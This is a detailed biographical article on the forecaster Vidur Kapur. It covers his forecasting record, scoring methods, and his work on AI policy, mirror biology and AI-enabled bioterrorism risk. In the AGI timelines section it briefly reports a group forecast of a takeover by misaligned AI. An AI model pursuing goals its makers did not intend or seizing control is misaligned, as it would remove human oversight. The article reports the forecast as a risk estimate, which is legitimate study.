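# Vidur Kapur: forecasting career, track record and work on catastrophic risk

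## Education, route into forecasting and professional roles

Vidur Kapur is a UK-based forecaster who estimates the probability of wars, epidemics, political changes and developments in artificial intelligence (AI). Kapur studied medicine and public health, holds the title of Superforecaster, and belongs to Samotsvety and Sentinel, two small groups that forecast catastrophic risks. Kapur also appears on the leaderboards of public forecasting sites and helped to review a 2025 report on AI and bioterrorism. Some machine-compiled profiles have mixed Kapur up with an American stand-up comedian of the same name.

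### Probability forecasting and the Superforecaster title

A probability forecaster answers a question with a number instead of a yes or no. The question comes with a deadline and a rule for settling it, which leaves less room to argue afterwards about what the forecast meant. In December 2025, Kapur put the chance of an invasion at 6% for Moldova, 5% for Armenia and 1% for Georgia, under the account name VidurKapur on a public site run by RAND, an American research organisation. It was Kapur's thirtieth forecast on that question. Kapur had lowered the figure for Georgia from 2% only because fewer days remained in which an invasion could happen.

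If a forecaster gives a 6% chance to each of hundreds of events, about six in every hundred should happen, so an invasion of Moldova would not have proved the 6% forecast wrong. Sites can rank users by their accuracy over many questions, using scoring rules such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome.

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, created by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and their colleague Don Moore. The project competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and gave the name to the top 2% of its forecasters each year, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Tetlock found that habits of thought mattered more to accuracy than specialised knowledge, which helps explain why someone trained in medicine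 forecasts geopolitical events such as invasions in the Caucasus.

Superforecaster is now a trademark of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. The company sells custom forecasts, a monitoring tool and training, so it has a commercial interest in the title's prestige. Forecasters come to its notice through their results, and there is no exam. *Leonard Barrett*, a short biography from the Federation of American Scientists, documents one case. Barrett began forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, finished seventh of almost 7,000 people in a two-year challenge on the public site Good Judgment Open, and then became an accredited Superforecaster.

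Samotsvety described Kapur as a Good Judgment Superforecaster in an entry dated 27 May 2023. At that time, clients had few ways to buy forecasts of this quality except from superforecasters. Hiring a team of them cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted AI agents in five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a public tournament.

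### Education

Kapur's degrees are in medicine and public health. Samotsvety lists both degrees, and Kapur's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum names both subjects. Neither biography gives a university or graduation year, or mentions work as a doctor. Kapur was still at school around 2014 and held both degrees by May 2023.

Some machine-compiled profiles of the forecaster also list the London School of Economics and the University of Chicago. Both belong to the comedian of the same name, who confirmed the London degree in an interview with Windy City Times (2012) and talked about a previous career at consulting firms, including Deloitte. Business Standard reported that the comedian went on from London to a master's degree at Chicago. The two cannot be the same person, because the comedian had already left the corporate world for the stage in 2012, when the future forecaster had not yet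 finished school.

### Effective altruism and utilitarianism

Kapur credits a school religious studies teacher with an early introduction to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Kapur explains that pupils in England hardly encounter secular ethics before the age of 13 or 14, and then as part of religious studies. Around 2014, the teacher noticed Kapur's utilitarian intuitions in class discussions of animal experiments and assisted dying, and gave Kapur a copy of *Practical Ethics* by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Kapur later read Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, which argues that people in rich countries should give far more to relieve extreme poverty. Kapur claims only that the book from the teacher brought them to effective altruism earlier than they would otherwise have come.

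Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Kapur lists utilitarianism among their interests, and a biography in Sentinel's newsletter that fits Kapur but doesn't name its subject begins with the word "Utilitarian". Kapur discusses the view most fully in comments on the forum, but several of these describe what utilitarians in general believe, so they only partly express Kapur's own views.

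In one group of comments, Kapur explains how many effective altruists can call themselves impartial while also thinking that a being's capacities, above all its capacity to suffer, affect how much it matters. He draws on the utilitarian tradition. Jeremy Bentham held that any being that can suffer deserves at least some moral weight, and that the amount depends on how much it can suffer. Singer, when he was a preference utilitarian, called for equal consideration of the comparable interests of all sentient beings. Classical utilitarians give equal weight to each unit of pleasure or suffering, whatever the species, gender or race of the being that feels it, so they can be impartial and still think some animals matter much more than others.

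Kapur applies this to a fish and a human who each want something. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure would put the fish first if satisfying its desire produced more pleasure, even allowing for the possibility that fish feel pleasure less intensely. If a fish enjoyed its meal a tenth as much as a person did, to use a made-up ratio, ten fish eating would count as much as one person eating. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, raises the possibility that, with enough fish, their total pleasure could exceed humanity's. Kapur replies that, on the utilitarian view, this is no objection to the theory, and that thinking otherwise would be speciesist, meaning prejudiced in favour of one's own species.

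Much then depends on the ratio, and no instrument can measure the intensity of a fish's pleasure. Kapur acknowledged that the comparison was an open research question and pointed to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with a project on the moral weight of different animals. They also conceded that not all effective altruists are utilitarians, although most of those who answer community surveys seem to be.

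In one comment, Kapur congratulated the Shrimp Welfare Project for its part in a pledge by the British supermarket Waitrose to stun all its warm-water shrimps by the end of 2026.

Kapur also knows the history of the movement's Victorian forerunners well. In a long comment on how the English utilitarians coped with setbacks, Kapur discusses Bentham's failed prison scheme, John Stuart Mill, who used a political defeat in the 1840s to finish *A System of Logic*, and Edwin Chadwick, whose report on sanitation inspired the Public Health Act of 1848 and who later lost his post. Of the three, Kapur wanted to know more about Chadwick, perhaps unsurprisingly for a utilitarian with a public health degree. Kapur judged the Act's direct effect "modest at best", partly because officials enforced it laxly.

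### From public health to forecasting

How Kapur got from there to forecasting is much less clear, and no first-person account of the start is known. One early record is of a COVID-19 tournament run by a successor to the original Good Judgment Project, in which Kapur placed well. A pandemic would have been a natural first subject for someone with their training. Kapur may have begun that way, as Barrett did, but this is a guess.

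Kapur may also have come to forecasting through effective altruism, a movement that has taken a close interest in the field and helped to fund it. He had joined Samotsvety by May 2023. The group lists sixteen forecasters, including a philosopher, several economists and a machine learning student. Others with a background in health, like Kapur, include Gregory Lewis, a former public health doctor who moved into biosecurity, and Juan Cambeiro, who studied epidemiology. Samotsvety became known when three other members, Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, won a team competition in 2020 and 2021, so those victories are not part of Kapur's own record.

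Sempere also helps to lead Sentinel, a non-profit that tries to spot large-scale catastrophes early and publishes a weekly brief on warning signs. Sentinel lists Kapur on its five-person foresight team, which does the forecasting, along with Sempere and Tolga Bilge, another member of Samotsvety. The overlap suggests that Kapur came to Sentinel through colleagues, although neither organisation has described how it recruited them.

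Machine-compiled profiles also wrongly give Kapur a job at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, probably because they confuse Kapur with Bilge. Sentinel's newsletter prints its contributors' biographies one after another without names. One reads "AI Policy Researcher at ControlAI", and the next describes a Superforecaster who studied medicine and public health. A program that merged the two would produce this error. Bilge claims the ControlAI job on Bluesky in almost the same words, and Kapur's own list of roles does not include it.

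Kapur's forum profile lists forecasting work at Good Judgment, the Swift Centre, Samotsvety, Sentinel, RAND and a hedge fund. The evidence for these entries is uneven. Samotsvety and Sentinel confirm their own, but the support for the Good Judgment entry comes from Samotsvety rather than the company.

An account in Kapur's name, VidurKapur, appears on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly INFER. The platform collects probability estimates on policy questions from members of the public who sign up, so the account is not evidence of a job at RAND. In November 2024 it had 132 forecasts, all made within the previous year, so Kapur's activity under that name began no earlier than late 2023. One of the latest gave a 5% chance on a question about Middle East diplomacy, up two points after Donald Trump's election victory. Kapur had argued beforehand that Trump might try to bring Saudi Arabia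 and Israel together, but that fundamental hurdles remained. By mid-December 2025 the account had made 442 forecasts on 38 questions.

Kapur's role at the Swift Centre is harder to confirm. The centre is a non-profit that publishes forecasts by experienced forecasters and finance professionals, with their reasoning. By July 2022 it had received $2 million from the Future Fund, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, according to the EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*. Samotsvety identifies Bilge and Jared Leibowich as Swift Centre forecasters but does not list Kapur as one. This may mean only that Kapur joined after May 2023, when the group last updated the entry. Kapur is the only source for this role and for the one at a hedge fund, which Kapur does not name. Kapur has not said what the hedge fund work involved, though funds of this kind trade on expectations about elections,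 wars and interest rates, and so have an obvious use for forecasters.

Kapur's profile also mentions biosecurity research, which aims to prevent dangerous natural, accidental or deliberate outbreaks. The phrase comes after the list of forecasting jobs and next to animal welfare, AI risk and utilitarianism, so it could describe either an interest or a job. No biosecurity paper can be confidently credited to Kapur.

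Kapur's part in other people's research is documented. For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, including Kapur, reviewed a model of how AI might change the risk of a deliberately caused epidemic. The superforecasters gave estimates for every step of the model in spring 2025. Each received $400 for work that Righetti expected to take about five hours. Righetti published the reviewers' names but kept their individual answers anonymous.

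The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters to Righetti for the quality of their answers in an earlier survey on the same subject, so Kapur had taken part in that one too. The organisers of the earlier survey had invited superforecasters for their results in geopolitical tournaments, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. So Kapur entered this research as a generalist with a good forecasting record, despite having degrees in medicine and public health.

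## Accuracy in scored forecasting

Most of Kapur's forecasting record consists of Brier scores from two public sites, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and a high place in one COVID-19 tournament. Kapur did better than the typical participant on both sites and in the tournament, but some of the results are based on very few questions.

### How the Brier score works

For a yes-or-no question, each of the two outcomes counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The scorer squares the gap between the forecast and the result for each outcome, then adds the two squares. Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and it rains. The forecast was 0.2 too low for rain and 0.2 too high for no rain. Each gap squared is 0.04, so the score is 0.08 (Honner, 2023, *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*). Someone who said 50% would score 0.50 whatever the weather, and someone who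 said 70% and then had a dry day would score 0.98. Scores range from 0, the best possible, to 2, for a forecaster who was certain and wrong.

Good Judgment Open counts both outcomes of a yes-or-no question when it calculates Brier scores. Some forecasters count only one, which halves every score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses the one-outcome method, under which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 instead of 0.5.

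Forecasters can't improve their Brier scores, on average, by exaggerating. If the real chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)². The second term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when q equals p. The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which skill can't reduce. It is 0.50 for a coin toss but only 0.095 for an event with a 5% chance. A mediocre forecaster who sticks to easy questions can therefore get a better score than an excellent one who answers hard ones.

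### Good Judgment Open

According to Samotsvety, Kapur's Brier score on Good Judgment Open was 0.276, about a quarter lower than the median of 0.372. The median differs for each member of the group, presumably because it covers only the questions that member answered.

A forecaster who put 63% on the right answer every time would score about 0.276, and one who put 57% on it would score about 0.372. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds use the same conversion between scores and probabilities for their Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. But no one favours the right answer every time. A more realistic forecaster who says 83% on every question and is right 83% of the time would average about 0.28. If both figures were 75%, the average would be about 0.375.

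Eleven other members of Samotsvety list a ratio. The best is 0.63, for Jonathan Mann, and the worst is 0.82, for the pseudonymous belikewater. Kapur ties with Sam Glover for seventh of the twelve. Kapur has the worst plain Brier score in the group, but the median score on the questions Kapur answered is also the worst, so other people did badly on them too.

These comparisons are weak because the twelve people chose different questions at different times, which the ratio only partly corrects for. If Kapur's questions were close to 50/50, even a perfect forecaster could not have scored far below the median, and 0.74 would be more impressive than it looks. But the median would be easier to beat if the other people answering were careless.

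A forecaster's place on the list depends on effort as well as skill, so the list is not a ranking of ability. Glover's score got significantly worse after he became inactive in late 2021, probably because his old forecasts went stale. Juan Cambeiro, who comes eleventh of the twelve with a ratio of 0.79, won Good Judgment Open's challenge on the 2020 US election and a COVID-19 forecasting tournament run by IARPA.

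Kapur's figures are also old. Samotsvety dates the entry to 27 May 2023, but the same numbers appeared when it first added Kapur to its website. That version is dated 22 January 2032, presumably a slip for 2023. If so, the score excludes any predictions Kapur has made on the forecasting site since January 2023.

### The COVID-19 tournament and the Superforecaster title

Kapur came fourth in the COVID-19 tournament of the Good Judgment Project 2.0, on both initial and final forecasts. Initial forecasts are presumably participants' first estimates on each question, and final forecasts are their estimates after any updates. If so, Kapur's forecasts ranked fourth even before any updates.

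Kapur's fourth place is hard to judge because Samotsvety doesn't give the number of entrants. It is also unclear how the organisers chose and scored the questions. The best clue to the tournament's date is the entry for another member, Greg Justice, who was seventh for initial accuracy on 11 September 2022, so a ranking existed by then.

Kapur was a Superforecaster by the time Samotsvety added the entry, so probably by January 2023. Kapur mentions forecasting for Good Judgment but not when it began. Since the original tournaments ended in 2015, the company has recruited new Superforecasters from the top few forecasters on Good Judgment Open, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Kapur was still at school around 2014, so almost certainly qualified that way.

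Good Judgment invites the site's top performers to compete to become Superforecasters. It recruits each autumn and asks for forecasts on at least 100 questions, according to a company notice copied into a comment on *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*, Bayesian's question on a play-money prediction market. If the company already worked this way in 2022, Kapur got the title that autumn at the latest, and the score of 0.276 probably rests on 100 questions or more. That would make the score fairly solid evidence, since it takes about 100 separate questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

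### The RAND Forecasting Initiative

RAND's platform ranked its users by relative Brier score, which measures a forecaster's accuracy against the crowd's, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains. Roughly, if the crowd scored 0.10 on a question and a forecaster scored 0.08, the forecaster's relative score would be -0.02, and a negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the crowd. This comparison is fairer than the one between Samotsvety's members because everyone who answers a question faces the same uncertainty, and subtracting the crowd's score removes most of its effect.

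In mid-December 2025, Kapur had a relative Brier score of -0.062113 and ranked 31st, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Kapur's account had made 442 forecasts, 272 of them in the 2025 season. Those 272 covered only 27 questions, about ten forecasts per question, because Kapur repeatedly updated earlier forecasts.

The score itself rests on even fewer questions, only eight, which is far too few to separate skill from luck. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also published Kapur's results for each question. Ten of the questions closed between July and October 2025, but two of those were scored only on forecasts from December 2024. The results for the other eight add up to exactly -0.062113. Nearly three-quarters of that total comes from a single question, about how many cases of German-language disinformation would originate in pro-Kremlin media over a year.

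The longer list is more encouraging. On the twenty most recent questions, Kapur beat the crowd on fifteen, did worse on four and matched it on one. A forecaster with an even chance of beating the crowd on each question would do this well about one time in a hundred, if the questions were independent.

However, many of the questions were about unlikely events, such as Vladimir Putin losing the Russian presidency by July 2025, and on these a forecaster can beat the crowd most of the time by giving slightly lower probabilities. Suppose the crowd gives an event 4% and the forecaster says 2%. The forecaster gains 0.0024 if the event doesn't occur, but loses about 0.078 if it does. A forecaster whose probabilities are habitually too low can therefore beat the crowd on many questions before one of the unlikely events happens.

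Kapur's best result on the list was on whether Israel and Saudi Arabia would publicly acknowledge within six months that they were resuming the process of normalising relations. They did not, and Kapur scored -0.0752 for forecasts made between 6 December 2024 and 1 January 2025, a bigger margin over the crowd than in the whole 2025 season up to mid-December. A gap of that size suggests that the crowd had put the chance at about 20% or higher. Kapur's earlier scepticism about a deal seems to have helped.

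Kapur did worse than the crowd in forecasting when a ceasefire or peace agreement between Russia and Ukraine would first take effect. The score of +0.005627 was the worst of the twenty, but the loss was only about a thirteenth the size of the gain on Israel and Saudi Arabia.

The ceasefire question also helps to explain why two saved copies of Kapur's profile give different ranks. The copy from mid-December 2025 ranks Kapur 31st. The copy that ranks Kapur 46th is later, because it includes the ceasefire question and three others that closed on 1 January 2026. Together those four questions added 0.006414 to Kapur's score, which would bring the 2025 total to about -0.0557. Kapur's score therefore worsened slightly at the end of the year, and other forecasters may have improved theirs on the same questions.

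Neither copy gives the number of people ranked. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ranked 375 people in 2023 and 167 in 2024. If the 2025 field was about as large as in 2024, Kapur was in the top fifth in December and just outside the top quarter in January. The best forecasters of earlier seasons had much larger margins. Molly Hickman, another member of Samotsvety, came fourth in 2021 with a relative score of -1.624. But a season's score is a sum, so it tends to grow with the number of questions, and Kapur's score covered only eight questions by mid-December.

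RAND has since closed the platform. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive has final leaderboards for seven seasons, but Kapur's profile lists six, from 2020 to 2025. The seventh was presumably in 2026. Kapur's result that season, if they took part, is unclear.

### Human and AI forecasters

AI has made the accuracy behind the Superforecaster title much less scarce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, beat the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and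 rarely updated, when they normally do better in teams. The forecasting site Metaculus made a more direct comparison in spring 2026, with people and bots answering the same 99 questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026) reports that the team of ten professionals beat the team of ten leading bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, too little to rule out luck. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus also found that nine of the professionals outscored every individual bot. The title is still good evidence that Kapur forecast unusually well over many questions, but a client who wants an accurate probability on an ordinary question no longer needs to hire a Superforecaster. Skilled people may keep an edge for longer on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers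 told Alexander in November 2026 that they thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters.

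## Forecasts about AI and biological risk

Kapur has published only a few forecasts about AI or biology under their own name, most of them about what governments and companies would do. The more dramatic numbers linked to Kapur, such as a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, are group forecasts, and Kapur may not have contributed to one of them.

### AI law and the technology industry

In December 2025 Kapur was forecasting whether the United States would pass a federal law regulating AI before the end of the year. The question was the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates...*. To count, a bill had to become law, explicitly mention AI and create binding requirements, such as safety standards or banned uses. Executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws did not count. Bills like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans the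 publication of intimate AI-generated images without the subject's consent, also did not count because they regulate content rather than AI systems.

Kapur thought the country was moving in the opposite direction. Donald Trump had just signed an executive order meant to limit states' power to regulate AI. The order could not settle the question, but it was good evidence of the kind of bill Trump would want to sign. Forecasters on the site also explain why they might be wrong. Kapur answered that the order might be unlawful and that Congress might move towards regulation, but that neither would happen before 2026.

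Congress passed no such law. The outcome was easy to forecast with about two weeks left, and the crowd's final forecast was 1%. Kapur's public entry gives reasoning but no probability. Kapur's score was almost the same as the crowd's, so Kapur's probability was presumably also very low.

Kapur's caveats applied better to the following year. In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which asks AI developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. Members of both parties were sponsoring a bill in Congress that would override state laws. The substance of federal regulation was still uncertain, according to *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Brooks Pierce.

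A year earlier, Kapur had forecast whether Microsoft would announce by the end of 2024 that it was closing or moving its AI research lab in China. With six weeks left, Kapur did not change the forecast in response to Trump's election victory. The victory might have persuaded Microsoft that the lab was now too great a political risk, but the Biden administration had also been tough on China, especially over AI, so Kapur saw less of a change than the headlines might suggest.

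In the same month, because of September's data, Kapur went from 95% to 100% confident that the Americas would account for at least 28% of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2024. The site rounds its figures, so the actual forecast may have been slightly below 100%. Kapur clearly beat the crowd on that question, but scored almost the same as the crowd on whether Nvidia, which makes AI chips, would be the world's most valuable company on 31 May 2025. None of these questions was about how capable or dangerous AI would become.

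### Mirror biology

Kapur's clearest personal numerical forecasts on biological risk are about mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, and all natural life uses the same form of each. Mirror organisms, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants, or spread through ecosystems like an invasive species. In 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative published questions on the subject to inform research for policymakers and the US intelligence community. The initiative thought the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away.

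On 30 November 2025, Kapur gave a 56% chance that a government agency in the US, the EU or the UK would put mirror biology under dual-use oversight by the end of 2030. Dual-use rules cover research that someone could misuse to cause harm. The crowd's figure was 46%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025). Kapur also gave a 66% chance that an international forum would formally address mirror organisms as a biosecurity concern by the same date, compared with the crowd's 64%.

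The first event is much harder to bring about. *Will government agencies in the U.S., EU, or UK classify mirror biology* (2025) requires binding action by an agency, such as attaching conditions to research funding, so advice doesn't count. For the second event, a working paper under the Biological Weapons Convention or a statement by G7 health ministers would be enough under the rules of *Will mirror organisms be formally addressed as a biosecurity concern* (2025). Yet Kapur put the two events only 10 points apart, compared with the crowd's 18. Kapur apparently thought that governments that discussed mirror life were fairly likely to regulate it too.

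Kapur briefly gave a reason on each side. Some experts were beginning to suggest that national governments, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the weapons convention should deal with mirror biology, but officials might not consider the risk acute enough to deserve their attention. That objection seems strong to the extent that governments tend to put off problems a decade away. Kapur didn't explain in these notes why the forecast on regulation was 10 points above the crowd's, but these were Kapur's sixth forecasts on each question, and Kapur may have argued the case more fully in earlier ones.

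Neither forecast will count towards Kapur's score, because RAND set both questions as unscored. It stopped taking forecasts on 1 July 2026, four and a half years before the deadline. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), which RAND researchers published later that month, proposes a plan to stop anyone in the world from creating mirror organisms. The WHO has also published a *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*. Whether this settles the second question depends on whether an explainer counts as WHO guidance.

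### Samotsvety's AGI timelines

Samotsvety has published group forecasts on AI, nuclear war and ordinary geopolitics, and some of the best documented date from before Kapur's time there. In September 2022 the group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe prevented it. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The figure combined eleven forecasts. Eli Lifland, who ran the survey, thanked ten other people for their forecasts, and Kapur was not among them.

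The group's nuclear forecast that October leads to the same conclusion. Samotsvety (2022) gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. It printed seven individual estimates and thanked seven forecasters, and Kapur was again not among them.

Kapur first appears in January 2023, when the group met to update its AGI forecasts at the request of the research organisation Epoch. Kapur therefore probably joined between October 2022 and January 2023, but could have joined earlier and skipped both autumn exercises.

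Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, defined the arrival of AGI as the development of a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test. The judges try hard to identify the machine, and the human contestants can consult experts and answer general and specialist questions better than 95% of people. To pass, the AI must convince at least half of the judges that it is more human than at least a third of the human contestants.

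Eight people submitted forecasts. Their mean probability of AGI was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Using the geometric mean of the odds instead changed these figures by no more than one percentage point. David Atkinson, who was adding the forecasts to Epoch's literature review, fitted a curve to each person's answers before combining them and got 28%, 59% and 89%.

The forecasts differed far more from person to person than from method to method. Individual forecasts for 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%. One person thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, while another didn't expect the chance to reach 50% until 2060.

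Yagudin and colleagues thanked ten people, including Kapur, for "contributing to the discussion and/or submitting forecasts", so Kapur may have done either or both. If all eight forecasts came from people on that list, at least two of the ten didn't submit one. All but Kapur and Aaron Ho had also forecast in September 2022, and Yagudin and colleagues said the set of forecasters was very similar to the previous one. This is consistent with the eight earlier forecasters making all the forecasts while Kapur and Ho only joined the discussion, but it doesn't prove it. If Kapur did submit a forecast, nobody outside the group can tell which one is his, because the published table labels its rows F1 and F3 to F9 instead of giving names.

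The previous exercise had produced a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Yagudin and colleagues attributed the rise partly to the extra time they had spent thinking about the subject and using the latest AI systems. Some members still gave weight to sceptical estimates based on very general statistical rules, but the group now relied more on thinking through how AI might progress year by year. The two sets of forecasts are only loosely comparable because the earlier survey had defined AGI by its effect on the economy.

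A commenter called aogara objected to the new definition because judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. An AI could also pass the test and change little, perhaps because it cost too much to run. Misha Yagudin replied that the forecasters had been free to follow the spirit of the definition instead of its letter. This deals with these cases but gives up some of the precision needed to score a forecast.

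The group also acknowledged that its track record was weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2050, because the record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within a year.

The January 2023 averages are a poor guide to what any of the eight forecasters, and Kapur in particular, would say in late 2026. The group met about seven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and AI has since passed some tests years earlier than forecasters expected, including a virology test that Kapur probably had to forecast.

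### AI and bioterrorism

The virology test was part of a survey that Kapur took before reviewing Luca Righetti's report on bioterrorism. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that chance would change if AI reached each of thirteen levels of ability, and if governments and companies took precautions.

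The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. The researchers and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025.

In a scenario where AI gave many non-experts new laboratory skills, the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

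The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the generalists' results were similar to the experts'. Kapur was one of the 22 generalists. The institute later recommended Kapur to Righetti, who did not know the superforecasters' views, so the recommendation does not indicate whether Kapur thought the risk was high or low.

Righetti considered a narrower question, covering only epidemics caused deliberately by one person or a very small group. In his model, he starts with the number of people who might have the ability, then estimates how many would try, how many would succeed and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. In the main AI scenario, future systems pass two thresholds, one for help with laboratory work and one for help with planning, and nobody takes extra precautions.

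The reviewers worked from an early draft. After filling in the model, they saw the result their figures implied and gave an overall judgement, which could differ from it. Righetti then circulated a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and let the reviewers revise their own.

| Yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker | Before the AI thresholds | After both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
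| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| The six experts alone | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |

The reviewers' main figures are medians, and the brackets show 90% ranges. The reviewers' estimate of expected annual deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000, and Righetti's rose from 2,000 to 14,000.

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but this is weaker support than it looks because they had read his estimates and arguments before giving their own, which may have pulled their answers towards his. Righetti acknowledged the problem and saw it as a trade-off for giving people more information. The participants in the larger survey had not seen his figures.

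Individual estimates also differed greatly, which the medians don't show. On several parts of the model, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. Righetti found much larger differences within each group than between the groups. The median superforecaster's estimate of how likely science graduates were to attempt an attack was about three times Righetti's, but the median superforecaster also thought that fewer people without such training had the means than Righetti did.

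If the reviewers' 0.1% in the table is a plain median, at least three of the five superforecasters put the risk, before any help from AI, at about 0.1% or lower. A median of 0.1% means that at least six of the eleven reviewers answered about 0.1% or less, and no more than three of those six can be experts, because the experts' own median was 0.2%. Kapur may have been among those superforecasters or may have given a much higher figure.

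A median of five answers is always one person's answer, so some of the superforecasters' medians could be Kapur's exact numbers. But the answers are anonymous, and the person in the middle can change from one question to the next. The reviewers' comments that Righetti printed are also anonymous. Some of them discuss how social and economic conditions affect the spread of disease, and any of the six experts could have written those as easily as Kapur, who has a public health degree.

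A later experiment suggested that AI was less useful in the laboratory than its scores on written tests implied. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Among those with access to AI and the internet, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27%. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, while the virologists' median was 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

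Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. The second finding is already dated, because the experiment used models from mid-2025. The forecasters expected AI to help novices more in later years, and said that a fivefold improvement in novices' success would roughly double the risk of an outbreak. Thirty of the 77 were superforecasters, but Parry and colleagues did not name them, so it is unclear whether Kapur took part.

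## Work at Sentinel

Kapur has forecast for Sentinel since at least August 2024. Its weekly brief contains group forecasts, which show the kind of work Kapur does there but not Kapur's individual views.

### Founding and teams

Nuño Sempere and the software engineer Rai Sur founded Sentinel in 2024. They began that March with a $10,000 trial, funded through the donation site Manifund. In July they raised another $85,000, part of which paid the forecasters' first salaries. By 13 August the foresight team consisted of Kapur, Sempere, Tolga Bilge and one other member of Samotsvety, so Kapur joined within months of the trial and may have been there from the start. The founders wrote that Kapur had worked as a biosecurity researcher, which suggests that the biosecurity research in Kapur's forum profile was a job and not just an interest.

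Leif Sigrúnsson has since joined, and Sentinel still listed Kapur among its five forecasters in July 2026. The work is part-time. In a 2025 appeal for funds, Sentinel said its forecasters accepted less than the market rate because they believed in the mission. It was spending about $85,000 a year on forecasting, or $17,000 per forecaster if split equally. This helps explain why Kapur has also forecast for so many other organisations.

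The founders also wanted a second team to act on the warnings. Under the plan on Sentinel's 2024 website, forecasters would alert an emergency response team first and then the public, and would keep forecasting while the team responded. Possible triggers included North Korean missile tests, a large cyberattack, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joking that his company had achieved AGI.

The model for Sentinel's responders was VaccinateCA, a group of mostly technology workers who phoned pharmacies during the COVID-19 pandemic to find out which had vaccine doses, and published the answers. Nobody had been responsible for telling the public where the doses were, so pharmacies had been throwing away doses that people wanted. In a future crisis, Sentinel's responders would look for similar gaps and might build a website, gather data or press officials to act.

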